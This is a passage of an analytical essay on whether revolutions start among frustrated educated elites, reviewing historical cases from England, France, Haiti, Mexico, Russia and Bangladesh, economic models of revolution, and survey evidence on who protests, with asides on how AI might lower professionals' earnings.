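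Skilled Egyptians were especially poorly paid. Egyptians with some college education earned more than 13 times as much in the United States as similar people did in Egypt, compared with about ten times as much for those with no more than secondary schooling. In Jordan, where the unrest was less severe, this ratio was slightly lower for the college-educated than for those with secondary schooling.

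The researchers also used the World Values Survey, which asks people about their political activities. Across 40 countries, people with at least some secondary education were more willing to attend lawful demonstrations where schooling had increased a lot, but only if unemployment was also high.

In an earlier paper, they studied individuals, using nearly 200,000 survey responses from 84 countries. They predicted each person's position on the income scale from education, age, occupation and other characteristics, then compared it with the person's actual position. Among people who earned less than predicted, education was more strongly linked to demonstrating, striking and occupying buildings. There was no such pattern for signing petitions or discussing politics.

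AI might similarly leave professionals earning less than their qualifications would once have brought them. But the survey cannot show whether earning less than expected drew people into politics. Some may earn less because they put politics ahead of their careers.

Campante and Chor also found that, between 1976 and 2010, rulers were more likely to lose power when schooling had risen and GDP per head was falling. Rulers can lose power in many ways besides revolution, and the researchers say their results do not mean that even protest is inevitable. Their educated group is also broad, and a Tunisian with a few years of secondary school has little in common with an American law graduate, although both may have expected a better job.

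People readily accepted this explanation. Many believed that Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor whose death by self-immolation set off the uprisings, was an unemployed university graduate. He had no degree, but the story spread because so many Tunisian graduates had trouble finding work.

### Bangladesh in 2024

In Bangladesh, a dispute over government jobs led much more directly to the government's fall. Before 2018 the state reserved 56 per cent of civil service posts for particular groups, including 30 per cent for the families of people who fought for independence in 1971. Students saw the 30 per cent quota as a way to reward supporters of the ruling Awami League. The government scrapped the quotas for senior posts after protests in 2018, but in June 2024 the High Court ordered it to restore them.

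Graduates wanted these posts because they had trouble finding other secure work. In the 2022 Labour Force Survey, unemployment was about 12 per cent among people with a university-level education, compared with about 3.5 per cent overall. Roughly 800,000 graduates were unemployed. Recent rounds of the civil service exam had drawn more than 300,000 applicants for about 3,000 posts.

If 300,000 people apply for 3,000 posts, each has a 1 in 100 chance when all posts are open. Reserving 56 per cent of the posts leaves 1,320 and lowers everyone else's chance to about 1 in 227. Most applicants would have failed under either system. As in China, the dispute was over a small chance of a valuable career, but in Bangladesh the rules also seemed unfair.

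The job quotas explain the start of the protests better than their outcome. In mid-July, police and ruling-party supporters attacked students, and the resulting deaths brought many more people onto the streets. On 21 July the Supreme Court cut the reserved share to 7 per cent, which met most of the original demand. The protests still resumed, now to remove the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, who fled to India on 5 August. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had been killed.

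This comes close to the definition of a revolution used here because a mass movement had forced out an entrenched government, although the constitution remained in force. The first protesters were objecting to blocked careers, a cause that many people understood. It probably took the killings and years of resentment at authoritarian rule to turn a campaign about jobs into one against the government.

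### Why more education usually goes with less violence

Most studies find less political violence in countries with more education, although one might expect more if educated people with poor prospects were especially dangerous. In a 2004 study of civil wars, Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found that the risk of a war starting within five years was about 8.6 per cent, rather than 11.5 per cent, when the share of boys in secondary school was 10 percentage points above average. In a 2019 systematic review of 42 statistical studies, Gudrun Østby, Henrik Urdal and Kendra Dupuy concluded that education generally reduces political violence.

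There are good reasons to expect less fighting where people have more schooling. Schooling usually raises earnings, so people have more to lose by fighting. It can also make them more willing to settle disputes peacefully, and a government that builds schools may win some loyalty. Countries with more schooling also tend to be richer and better governed, and researchers can only partly adjust for these differences.

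Researchers disagree partly because they study different outcomes. Much of the research on violence is about civil wars, often fought by poor rural recruits, while Campante and Chor studied demonstrations, strikes and changes of ruler. Education could both reduce armed conflict and increase protest. Sirianne Dahlum and Tore Wig, for example, found more protest in African regions with more education.

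An average can also hide opposite effects. Suppose schooling expands in ten countries. In eight of them, jobs keep pace and the risk of conflict falls by 2 percentage points. In the other two, jobs don't keep pace and the risk rises by 4 points. The risk still falls by an average of 0.8 points, so a study that looked only at schooling would correctly find that it reduces the risk on average, but would miss the two countries where it raises the risk.

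The Chinese study is consistent with this research, because abolishing the exam lowered the value of people's education without suddenly changing how educated they were. AI could do the same to graduates who have already finished their training. The generally peaceful record of educated countries is therefore only partly reassuring, since much of it comes from periods when more schooling led to better-paid work.

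## Who moved first in the major revolutions

If revolutions start at the top chronologically, elites should break with the regime before the crowd joins in. Few of the elites in the cases below lived on a salary, so they were not upper-middle earners.

Crane Brinton's *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938) compared the English, American, French and Russian revolutions and found divided ruling classes and disaffected writers before most of them. Theda Skocpol's *France, Russia, China* put more weight on states that break down under foreign pressure and on peasants who are free to revolt when that happens. The table gives the order of events in five cases, including Haiti and Mexico, which neither work covers. The table includes only open defiance, because elites complain under most regimes.

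| Revolution | First open break at the top | Entry of the masses | Who decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Parliament, November 1640 | London crowds, spring 1641 | Parliament's army |
| France | Nobles and high courts, 1787–88 | Peasants and Parisians, spring and summer 1789 | Peasants, Parisians and soldiers who would not fire on them |
| Haiti | White colonists, 1790 | Enslaved people, August 1791 | Armies of former slaves |
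| Mexico | Francisco Madero, 1910 | Rural rebels, from November 1910 | Regional armies |
| Russia | None before the crowd | Petrograd strikers, March 1917 | Mutinous soldiers, then the Bolsheviks |

### England, 1640 to 1642

Charles I had quarrelled with Parliament over taxes long before 1640. In 1629 two members held the Speaker down in his chair so that the Commons could pass resolutions against customs duties it had not approved. Charles then ruled without Parliament for eleven years, and this open split in the elite did not lead to revolution at the time.

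When Charles I imposed a new prayer book on Scotland in 1637, a riot broke out in Edinburgh, and nobles and church ministers soon organised national resistance. A Scottish army invaded England in 1640. Charles had to buy it off, and he recalled Parliament because only Parliament could grant him enough money.

The new Parliament met on 3 November and within about a week began proceedings against the Earl of Strafford, Charles I's most powerful minister. Its leaders were gentry and nobles who wanted regular parliaments, a say over taxes and a more Protestant church, but not a republic. Londoners joined in the following spring, when crowds outside Parliament demanded Strafford's death. By November 1641 the king's opponents had split, and a long list of grievances against the king passed the Commons by only eleven votes. Charles tried to arrest five members in January 1642, failed, left London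 and raised an army in August.

Parliament's leaders created an army that beat the king, but they could not control it. The army expelled the members of Parliament who still wanted a settlement with him, and those who remained put him on trial and executed him in 1649.

### France, 1787 to 1789

By the late 1780s the French crown had run out of lenders, largely because of its wars, most recently the American War of Independence. Calonne, the finance minister, wanted to tax nobles and clergy more heavily. In 1787 he put his plan to an Assembly of Notables, which resisted. So did the *parlements*, high courts whose judges had bought their posts and could not be dismissed by the king.

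Skocpol points out that nearly all these judges were wealthy. They were defending their tax privileges and property rights, so they acted to prevent a loss rather than in response to one. When Calonne's successor tried to override the courts in 1788, townspeople demonstrated in support of the judges. Army officers, who came from privileged families, were reluctant to suppress the protests. The king gave way and called the Estates General, an assembly that had last met in 1614.

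Peasants joined the revolution in the spring of 1789 for their own reasons. An industrial slump had begun in 1786, the winter of 1788 was severe and bread was expensive. Skocpol quotes a historian who thought France would have had widespread riots that summer whatever happened in politics. But the political crisis affected whom the rioters attacked and whether anyone stopped them. Villagers had just drawn up lists of grievances for the Estates General, and the government could no longer rely on its soldiers. Peasants moved on from bread riots to seizing the documents that recorded what they owed their lords.

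The Paris crowd that took the Bastille in July saved the new National Assembly from the king's troops. The Assembly's members included many lawyers and officials, and they were as anxious to protect property as the nobles were. According to a review of Skocpol's later book in The New York Review of Books, rural violence forced them and the nobles to give up feudal dues and tax immunities. The nobles had started the conflict to keep their privileges but lost many of them within about two years.

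### Haiti from 1791

Saint-Domingue, as Haiti was then called, was France's richest colony. It had about 500,000 enslaved people, roughly 30,000 whites and nearly as many free people of colour, some of whom owned plantations and slaves. White colonists used the revolution in France to demand self-government. In 1790 their assembly claimed the right to make the colony's internal laws, and the governor dispersed it by force. That October Vincent Ogé, a wealthy man of colour, led a few hundred men in a revolt for equal political rights. The colonial authorities executed him.

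None of these people wanted to free the slaves. In August 1791 the enslaved workers of the northern plain rose on their own initiative, killed planters and burned hundreds of plantations. A rumour had spread that the king had granted slaves three free days a week and that their masters were withholding them. The quarrel at the top may therefore have encouraged the revolt, but it does not explain why people wanted to escape slavery.

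Former slaves also decided the outcome. French commissioners abolished slavery in the colony in 1793, partly because they needed black soldiers against Spain, Britain and hostile colonists. When Napoleon later sent an army to regain control, it lost to disease and to the forces of Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who declared independence in 1804.

### Mexico from 1910

Porfirio Díaz had dominated Mexico since 1876. Francisco Madero, who came from one of the country's richest landowning families, ran against him in 1910, promising honest elections and an end to re-election. Díaz had him arrested and claimed victory. Madero escaped to Texas and called for a revolt to begin on 20 November.

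Few answered at first. But over the winter, Pascual Orozco and Pancho Villa built rebel forces in the northern state of Chihuahua, and in March 1911 villagers in Morelos, south of the capital, took up arms under Emiliano Zapata to recover land from the sugar estates. Díaz resigned in May. Workers had died in strikes at Cananea in 1906 and Río Blanco in 1907, but those strikes had not endangered the regime.

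Madero became president, but Zapata rebelled against him within weeks because Madero was slow to return land. In 1913 General Victoriano Huerta overthrew Madero, and soldiers murdered him. Regional armies then defeated Huerta and fought one another. The winners, led by the landowner Venustiano Carranza, adopted a constitution in 1917 that promised land reform, which had not been Madero's main aim.

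### Russia in 1917

Russia fits the sequence least well, although its elite had lost faith in Nicholas II. Brinton quotes the tsarist minister Protopopov, who recalled grand dukes attending gatherings where people mocked the imperial family. In November 1916 a liberal leader asked the Duma, Russia's parliament, whether the government's failures were stupidity or treason. Some politicians discussed a palace coup, but nobody carried one out.

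On 8 March 1917 women textile workers in Petrograd went on strike and demanded bread. Other workers joined them, and four days later soldiers of the garrison mutinied. Duma politicians set up a committee to take charge only after the mutiny. The generals advised Nicholas to abdicate, and he did so on 15 March. Brinton notes that even the revolutionaries took several days to realise that the crowds might bring down the dynasty.

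The liberals who formed a new government wanted a constitutional order and wanted to continue the war, while soldiers wanted peace and peasants wanted land. Skocpol cites a count of 5,724 rural disturbances in 1917, 87 per cent of them directed at landlords and only 4 per cent at the government. By the time the Bolsheviks took power in November with the support of workers and soldiers, the peasants had begun to divide up the estates for themselves.

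### The desertion of the intellectuals

Elites therefore clearly moved first in four of the five cases, and in Russia they had at least stopped defending the ruler. But those who moved first were mostly fighting over taxes and power, not lost earnings. They also lost control of events, in Madero's case within two years of taking office. These five cases are also all famous revolutions, and many elite quarrels have not led to one, as in England in 1629.

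Brinton thought that a loss of faith in the existing order among writers, teachers and preachers was an important warning sign, and he called this loss the "desertion of the intellectuals". He knew that such people complain in every society. Victorian England had many famous critics, but in his view they did not expect the government to change everyday life much or soon. In France before 1789, hardly any well-known writers defended the existing order, and most wanted to remake it completely.

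Brinton also looked for blocked careers, the part of his account closest to Turchin's theory, and found clear evidence of them in only two of his four revolutions, the French and the Russian. Young men went to Paris hoping to make their fortunes by writing and talking, and some were so poor that they could be seen washing their only shirts by the river. Brinton found similar competition among Russian intellectuals and clerks. He found almost none in colonial America and had great difficulty tracing it in England.

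Brinton believed that the upper classes of England, France and Russia were in economic trouble because their way of life had become more expensive and their rents and pensions could not keep up. This gives some support to the idea that elites turn on a regime when their own position worsens, but he did not compare these upper classes with nobles elsewhere who had the same problem and stayed loyal.

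Brinton wrote that desertion by itself "proves nothing", and that some or most of his signs of revolution could be found in almost any modern society at any time. He thought only an unusual combination of them mattered, and he could give no rule for recognising it in advance.

### State collapse and peasant revolt

Skocpol tried to explain why some regimes fell and similar ones survived. She studied *social revolutions*, which rapidly transform both the state and the class structure and involve revolts from below. In her account, three things have to coincide: the administration and army break down, peasants revolt on a large scale, and radical movements compete for power. The radicals come from what she calls marginal elites, educated people who look to the state for a career but usually lack noble rank or wealth. They can have a great effect only after the state has broken down, so in her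 account Turchin's counter-elite would become important late in the process.

A state's ability to cope with foreign competition depended on who ran it. Japan's reformers of the 1860s were officials without large estates of their own, and they could override landowners to build a modern army and economy. In France, as in China before 1911, landowners held power within the administration and could block new taxes. Such an elite is dangerous because it has the power to stop the state from collecting taxes. A lawyer whose fees collapse gains no such power, and loses money and probably influence.

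Russia had a different weakness. Its officials depended on the state and had carried out major reforms, but the First World War overwhelmed them. Skocpol compares 1917 with 1905, when many of the same groups rebelled over the same grievances and failed. The war with Japan had been smaller and had ended quickly, so the government could bring troops home and use them against the rebels. By 1917 the garrisons were full of tired recruits who would not fight the crowds. Educated Russians were discontented both times, and the main difference was the army.

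Peasants also need freedom to organise. French and Russian villages managed many of their own affairs with little daily supervision by landlords, so they could act together once the state stopped protecting the estates. Landlords in eastern Prussia kept much closer control. That region stayed quiet in 1848 and supplied the soldiers who crushed that year's German revolutions.

Haiti fits this part of the theory poorly, since enslaved plantation workers lived under far closer supervision than Prussian peasants and still revolted. Mexico fits the theory only in part. Díaz's government had balanced its budget since the 1890s and was not at war, so no foreign pressure had broken it before Madero's revolt, but the villages that followed Zapata do resemble Skocpol's self-governing communities.

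She was explaining revolutions in monarchies with large peasant populations, and no rich democracy today has a peasantry that could play the same part. Her evidence about armies applies more easily today. In France and Russia, conflict over the regime became a revolution only when the government could no longer use its soldiers.

### The threat from below

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, start from the opposite end of society. In their model a rich elite controls an undemocratic state, and the danger comes from the poor, who can threaten revolution. Acemoglu (2019), in *Lecture 8. Institutional Change and Democratization*, gives a simple version in which the poor prefer revolution to the status quo if

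*θ* > *μ*

Here *θ* (theta) is the elite's share of total income, and *μ* (mu) is the share of the economy's productive capacity that a revolution would permanently destroy. Without a revolution, the poor divide the rest of the income, 1 − *θ*. After one, the elite gets nothing and the poor divide what survives, 1 − *μ*. The poor therefore gain if the elite's share is larger than the share destroyed (*θ* > *μ*).

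Suppose 100 people have a total income of $5 million a year. Ten rich people earn $200,000 each, or 40 per cent of the total, and 90 poor people earn about $33,300 each. A revolution would destroy 30 per cent of output, and the 90 poor people would divide the remaining $3.5 million, or about $38,900 each. They would gain because the rich people's share of income is larger than the share of output destroyed.

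If $600,000 a year moved from the rich to the poor, the rich would earn $140,000 each, the poor would earn $40,000 each, and the elite's share of income would fall to 28 per cent. A revolution would then leave each poor person about $1,100 a year worse off, so the threat of one would disappear. If AI cut high pay and raised low pay in this way, it would make revolution less likely, whereas Turchin expects the losses of the well-paid to make it more likely.

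The model has only two classes, however, and upper-middle earners do not fit neatly into either. In the invented economy used earlier, with 80 care workers, 19 professionals and one capital owner, AI reduced the professionals' pay but enriched the owner. If the professionals count as elite, the elite's share falls only from 64 to 63 per cent. If only the owner counts, it rises from 22 to 31 per cent. A revolution that destroyed 30 per cent of output would then increase the other 99 households' total income, but some of them would lose. If they shared the remaining income equally, each would receive about $67,600, so a care worker on $44,000 would gain, while a professional on $160,000 would lose more than half. Professionals would have reason to join only if they expected the new regime to preserve much of their advantage.

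Even when *θ* exceeds *μ*, the elite may be able to prevent revolution by offering redistribution or extending the vote. But the poor cannot organise most of the time, which the lecture represents by setting *μ* at 1, so a promise made when they can may not last once the danger has passed. In the model, revolution happens when its costs are low and the poor do not believe that concessions will last. Giving them the vote is more convincing than a temporary handout because it lets them set future taxes. A later book by Acemoglu and Robinson, quoted on the blog *Thought Provokers*, adds a middle class that can press for democracy or reassure the rich that it will not be too costly for them.

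Acemoglu and Robinson argue that fear of revolution led elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden to extend the vote. This is evidence about reforms that avoided revolution. Of the five revolutions, Haiti's comes closest to their model, because the people at the bottom had the most to gain and did most of the fighting. But in their 2001 article they assume that participants receive private rewards and so face no collective-action problem, which leaves out one of the main reasons revolts are rare.

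### Rising groups without political rights

The political scientists Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that the main conflict is between two groups with money. A landed elite controls the state and can seize other people's income. Merchants, manufacturers and other members of a growing middle class have no political rights, so they demand them to protect their income. The poor play no active part in the basic model.

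The rising group rebels if

*p*(*U*ₚ − *U*ₐ) > *c*

*U*ₐ is what a group's members keep under autocracy, and *U*ₚ is what they would have if they controlled taxes and public spending. *p* is their chance of winning, and *c* is the cost of rebelling. A richer group has more to protect and a better chance of winning.

A hypothetical merchant earns $200,000 under a regime that seizes 30 per cent of it. If merchants took power, they would set a tax of 20 per cent and spend it on public services worth $10,000 to each of them. The merchant would then have the equivalent of $170,000 instead of $140,000. With a 40 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is $12,000, enough to justify spending $10,000 on the attempt.

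Suppose the merchant's income then falls to $160,000 and, because the group has fewer resources, its chance of success falls to 35 per cent. Victory is now worth $26,000, so the expected gain is $9,100, which is less than the cost of rebelling. On this theory too, AI losses would make well-paid professionals less of a threat. This assumes that the cost of rebelling stays fixed. If losing income also lowers that cost below $9,100, as it may for someone who has lost a job, the merchant still rebels. Professionals in a democracy also already have the vote, which gives them much of what the merchant is fighting for.

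Ansell and Samuels use the theory to explain why income inequality and land inequality might have opposite effects on democratisation. They compare China in 1880 with Britain in 1867, the year Britain extended the vote, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has it all. It was 0.24 in China, where nearly everyone was poor, and 0.51 in Britain, which had a large and prosperous middle class. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only an illustration. Ansell and Samuels also ran statistical tests, which showed that democratisation was more common where incomes were unequal and less common where land was unequally distributed.

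Saint-Domingue's wealthy free people of colour match their description well, and the English merchants who objected to taxes that Parliament had not approved match it to some extent. France does not fit, because the judges and nobles who first obstructed the king already had political power. Skocpol also thinks that merchants and industrialists had surprisingly little direct influence on the revolutions she studied. The theory is also about democratisation, which can come through negotiation without a revolution.

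### Why coups are more common than uprisings

The strongest statistical evidence that rulers should fear people near the top concerns coups. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* examines authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a constitutional process. Svolik could establish what happened to 303 of them.

| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
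|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed more than six times as many dictators as popular uprisings did. Svolik counts any forced removal by an insider as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. He includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, after which the Communist Party kept governing the Soviet Union much as before.

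As that example shows, a coup may replace only the person in charge, so the count doesn't settle whether revolutions start at the top. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that researchers who treat every change of leader as a change of regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent. Svolik's figures also cannot show how many of the 32 uprisings began with a split in the elite, because he classified how each leader fell and not the order of events beforehand.

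In his explanation, coups arise from a struggle for power between dictators and their allies, and falling incomes play little part. A dictator needs allies to govern but is tempted to take power from them, and their only effective defence is to threaten to remove him. These allies are generals, ministers and party officials, who, unlike most lawyers and consultants, can give orders to troops or the police.

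Insiders may also act in response to a popular uprising, or provoke one. In Romania in 1989, Nicolae Ceauşescu fell after protests spread and the army refused to go on using force. Svolik treats this as a popular uprising, although soldiers were indispensable to it. In Mexico, Huerta's 1913 coup was meant to end the disorder under Madero, but it provoked several rebel armies to fight against Huerta.

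## The social origins of revolutionary leaders and participants

The second and third meanings of "revolutions start at the top" are that leaders come from the upper strata and that participants do. The order of events does not show whether either is true. Most of the evidence on both claims is about education and occupation, and few studies record income. Educated people are common among revolutionaries, but they are also common in the governments that revolutionaries overthrow.

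### Lawyers on both sides

The political scientist Mostafa Rejai and the sociologist Kay Phillips collected the biographies of well over a hundred leaders for *World Revolutionary Leaders* (1983). Many came from middle-class families, went to university and trained for a profession such as law, teaching or medicine. That seems to support Turchin's point about lawyers who became revolutionaries.

In *Loyalists and Revolutionaries*, Rejai and Phillips compared revolutionaries with leaders who sought office peacefully, by appointment or election. They concluded that the two groups were basically the same type of person. The groups differed most in their access to positions of power. This could mean that blocked ambition turns politicians into revolutionaries, or that governments keep known opponents out of office.

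Invented figures for two countries show why the comparison matters.

| Share who are lawyers | Country with a revolution | Country without one |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Government leaders | 40% | 40% |
| Opposition leaders | 40% | 40% |

Lawyers are 80 times as common among the first country's revolutionaries as among its adults, but they are just as common in the government the revolutionaries are fighting and in the neighbouring country's peaceful opposition. The figures therefore show that lawyers are more likely than other adults to go into politics, but they don't explain why one country had a revolution. Real politics is somewhat similar. About half of American senators have law degrees, and leaders of democracies are more likely than dictators to have studied law.

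To test whether blocked careers make lawyers more likely to lead revolutions, historians would have to compare lawyers who cannot find legal work with those who can. Suppose a country has 10,000 lawyers, of whom 2,000 cannot find legal work, and 40 lawyers lead the revolution. If lacking legal work made no difference, about 8 of the 40 would come from the 2,000. If 24 did, lawyers without legal work would have been six times as likely as the others to lead it (1.2 per cent against 0.2 per cent). Historians rarely have the records for this calculation, and Bai and Jia did not have them for China.

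Knutsen and Wig surveyed roughly 1,000 country experts on which social groups supported and opposed some 2,000 political regimes between 1789 and 2020. Their data cover both sides of a conflict, but the groups are too broad to distinguish a successful lawyer from a failed one.

### The French deputies of 1789

The best-documented group of revolutionary leaders is the assembly that took power from Louis XVI. About two-thirds of the deputies of the Third Estate, who represented commoners, came from the law or the king's service. Most of these had held posts under the Crown, such as judge or mayor. Another 13 per cent or so of the deputies came from business and banking.

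Most of the deputies already held established positions. The king had summoned them and voters had chosen them, probably in part because they could speak in public and draft documents. *Becoming a Revolutionary* (Tackett 1996) uses the letters and diaries of more than a hundred deputies to trace how their views changed. Few arrived at Versailles wanting anything revolutionary. They were more interested in law, history and science than in abstract philosophy, and most of their radical ideas emerged during the Assembly's own debates and crises. Their backgrounds are therefore better evidence of whom French voters trusted in the spring of 1789 than of who was inclined to revolt.

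Money still divided them, although the historian George Taylor had argued that French nobles and wealthy commoners held similar fortunes and invested them in similar ways. Tackett, whose collective biography covers all 1,315 deputies, collected figures on fortunes, incomes and dowries and found that the Third Estate's deputies differed dramatically from the nobles in wealth, status and culture. A provincial judge could be rich by the standards of his town and still feel poor and slighted beside a duke. That would fit relative deprivation, but the judge could feel this way without having lost anything.

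### Were such men rising or declining?

The older Marxist account of the French Revolution held that a rising capitalist class took power from a feudal nobility. Alfred Cobban, a British historian, attacked this account in a 1954 lecture and in *The Social Interpretation of the French Revolution* (1964). He found few manufacturers or merchants among the revolutionary deputies, but many lawyers and minor office-holders. Many of the office-holders had bought their offices, as the judges of the *parlements* had, and Cobban thought these offices were losing value while businessmen grew richer. In his account, a declining professional class made the revolution and took over the better government posts.

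If Cobban were right, the French case would closely resemble the AI argument, because the leaders would be established professionals whose assets had lost value. But his evidence of decline was thin. William Doyle later found that the prices of offices had generally risen during the eighteenth century, although some had fallen. Barristers, who made up much of the group of lawyers among the deputies, did not need to buy an office to practise. Cobban's finding about who the deputies were has held up better than his explanation of why they acted.

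In a 1971 article on the "low-life of literature", the American historian Robert Darnton described the kind of struggling Paris writers whom Brinton had noticed. Much like Turchin's law graduates, they aspired to positions they couldn't get, because a small, well-connected circle had taken the pensions and academy seats. Many of these writers survived by writing scandalous pamphlets, and some spied for the police. Darnton argued that this humiliation made them hate the regime. Several later became prominent revolutionaries, including Jacques-Pierre Brissot and Jean-Paul Marat.

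Other historians have questioned how poor and excluded these writers were. Jeremy Popkin showed that wealthy patrons, including people at court, paid for many of the pamphlets, so a vicious attack on a minister might come from a rival minister's employee. Brissot was the son of a prosperous caterer. Marat had earned a good living as a doctor to the household guards of the king's brother, but was greatly disappointed when the Academy of Sciences rejected his research, so loss of recognition explains his radicalism better than loss of income does. The evidence also suffers from selection bias, since historians know about Brissot's early failures largely because he later became famous. Showing that failure made writers revolutionary would require following successful writers as well as unsuccessful ones who stayed loyal or kept out of politics.

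Darnton and Tackett could both be right. Tackett's book stops in 1790, and Darnton's writers gained most of their influence later, after the lawyers and judges of the first assembly had broken the old regime. On this reading, established professionals began the revolution and frustrated writers later radicalised it.

Lenore O'Boyle extended the argument to the revolutions of 1848 in an article on the "excess of educated men" in western Europe (1970). She argued that universities in Germany and France trained more men for law, medicine and government than those fields could employ, and that those who were disappointed turned to journalism and radical politics. Britain, whose larger commercial economy gave educated men more to do, avoided revolution. Her argument has an advantage over Cobban's and Darnton's because it includes a country that had no revolution.

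One comparison is weak evidence, however, especially since Britain had also widened its electorate in 1832. The timing also fits poorly, because the number of German students peaked around 1830 and then fell by roughly a quarter, well before 1848. O'Boyle's defenders can answer that trainee judges and officials might wait years for a paid post, so the large classes of 1830 could still have been waiting in the 1840s. A harder problem is that more than half of the members of the Frankfurt Parliament, the assembly that tried to unify Germany in 1848, were judges, officials or teachers paid by the state. The surplus graduates may have edited newspapers and addressed crowds, but voters again mostly elected men with jobs.

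### Who joined the crowds

The rank and file came from very different backgrounds from the leaders. George Rudé found that most of the 662 people on a list of those recognised for storming the Bastille were craftsmen, small shopkeepers and wage-earners. By contrast, Brinton found that members of the Jacobin clubs, the revolution's main political societies, paid more tax on average than other men in their towns.

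Recent revolutions have mostly been urban. *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution* (Beissinger, 2013) counts about 42 revolutions since 1980 in which at least 10,000 civilians took part and the rulers lost power. In 28 of them, crowds filled city centres to demand political freedoms or fair elections. National surveys covering a few of these included a question on whether respondents had taken part.

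*Explaining Divergent Revolutionary Coalitions* (Beissinger, Jamal and Mazur, 2015) uses surveys taken in 2011, a few months after the rulers of Egypt and Tunisia fell. In Egypt, 8 per cent of the 1,220 respondents said they had protested, compared with 16 per cent of the 1,196 in Tunisia. The table compares these protesters with the population.

| | Egypt: population | Egypt: participants | Tunisia: population | Tunisia: participants |
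|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least some university | 19% | 46% | 17% | 28% |
| Professionals | 5% | 17% | 3% | 5% |
| Manual workers | 10% | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| Students | 3% | 3% | 9% | 19% |
| Unemployed | 5% | 5% | 18% | 22% |
| Richest fifth by income | 20% | 29% | 20% | 28% |
| Poorest two-fifths | 40% | 20% | 40% | 27% |

In Egypt, people with some university education were 2.4 times as common among participants as in the population, but people in the richest fifth were only 1.4 times as common. About seven in ten participants in both countries came from outside the richest fifth. The most overrepresented income group among Egyptian participants was the middle fifth, which made up 34 per cent of them. The Egyptian figures rest on fewer than 100 participants, which is enough to show that an educated crowd need not be rich, but too few for small differences between income groups to mean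 much.

About 27 per cent of the Egyptian professionals in the survey had protested, more than three times the national rate. The third meaning of the claim that revolutions start at the top is therefore partly right for Egypt, if "the top" means the professions. It fits Tunisia less well, because students, workers and the unemployed also protested there in large numbers.

In Tunisia, after allowing for age and sex, the odds of protesting were about two and a half times as high for educated unemployed people as for people in the remaining groups, such as housewives. The less educated unemployed did not clearly differ from those remaining groups. Turchin would expect this pattern if frustrated graduates drive unrest. In Egypt, neither group of unemployed people clearly differed from the remaining groups, and participants were closer to middle age.

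Beissinger and colleagues attribute the contrast to government policy. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, had dismantled welfare protections that benefited the middle class but left some room for associations, and 43 per cent of participants belonged to one. Tunisia's ruler had suppressed independent associations, neglected the provinces and left many young people dissatisfied. The Egyptian part of this explanation resembles the claim that losses among the better-off cause revolutions. But participants were not asked whether they had personally lost benefits, so the link between the cuts and the protests is an inference from the country's history. Two-thirds of Egyptian participants named the economy as one of the two main reasons citizens had protested, but these were not necessarily their own reasons.

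Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, which overturned a falsified election, drew better-off participants. Beissinger called it a revolution "of the want-mores". In the survey of 1,801 adults that he used, nearly a fifth said they had protested and had voted for the opposition candidate. These participants had 34 square metres of living space per household member, compared with 26 for supporters who stayed at home and 22 for opponents. Only 12 per cent of participants placed themselves in the two lowest of seven social classes, compared with about 26 per cent of opponents.

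People with more to lose were thus more likely to take part. In a crowd of hundreds of thousands, the police can identify and punish very few, and someone with savings and a private employer can better withstand pressure from the state. Orange participants were more likely than others to work in the private sector. But half of the participants lived in western Ukraine, which has 18 per cent of the population, and 92 per cent of them were native Ukrainian speakers. They differed from opponents far more in region and language than in living space.

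Middle-class people who depend on the state may have more reason not to protest. In *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm*, Rosenfeld compared people surveyed at mass demonstrations in Russia with the wider population. She argues that when the middle class grows mainly in sectors that depend on the state, this weakens potential coalitions for democracy. In Egypt, however, government employees made up 21 per cent of participants but only about 12 per cent of the population. A state salary may discourage protest only as long as the state provides what it promised its employees.

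### "Middle class" is not the top fifth

In these surveys, "middle class" usually describes an occupation. The Egyptian category includes employers and professionals, but also government and private-sector employees, many of whom would have earned far less than the top fifth. *The Maidan and Beyond* also describes the median protester in Ukraine's later EuroMaidan uprising as middle class, but that gives little indication of their relative income.

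Only three of the works on leaders and participants discussed here use personal income: Tackett's book, the study of Egypt and Tunisia, and Beissinger's *The Revolutionary City*, which also compares participation by income fifth. The others rely on occupation, schooling, class or living standards. None of the works isolates people between the 80th and 99th percentiles. The richest fifth in the Egyptian and Tunisian surveys comes close, because the samples are small enough that hardly anyone in them is from the top 1 per cent.

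### Education in violent groups

Members of violent organisations face much greater risks than demonstrators, but in one Lebanese study they were no poorer or less educated than other people of their age. In 2003 the economist Alan Krueger and the historian Jitka Malečková compared 129 members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, who had died in its service with Lebanese people of similar age. About 28 per cent of the dead came from poor families, compared with 33 per cent of the population, and 47 per cent had at least secondary schooling, compared with 38 per cent. With only 129 cases, the difference in poverty could easily be due to chance, but the difference in schooling is less likely to be.

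The members of such a group can differ from the people who want to join because, as the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita pointed out, organisations choose among volunteers and prefer capable ones. If 1,000 poor men and 100 graduates volunteer and the organisation accepts 50 of each, half its members will be graduates, although ten times as many poor men volunteered. Lost income could therefore push people towards violence even if the group's members are no poorer than average.

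In a 2009 article, Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog assembled the biographies of about 400 members of violent Islamist groups, mostly from Muslim-majority countries. Of the 178 whose field of study they could establish, 78 (44 per cent) had chosen engineering, far above its share of students. Engineering faculties took some of the ablest students, and their degrees had once led to secure, prestigious jobs, but these became scarce when Middle Eastern economies stalled. Engineers were not overrepresented in Saudi Arabia, where they continued to find good work. Because it compares engineers in different job markets, this exception is useful evidence that blocked careers played a role.

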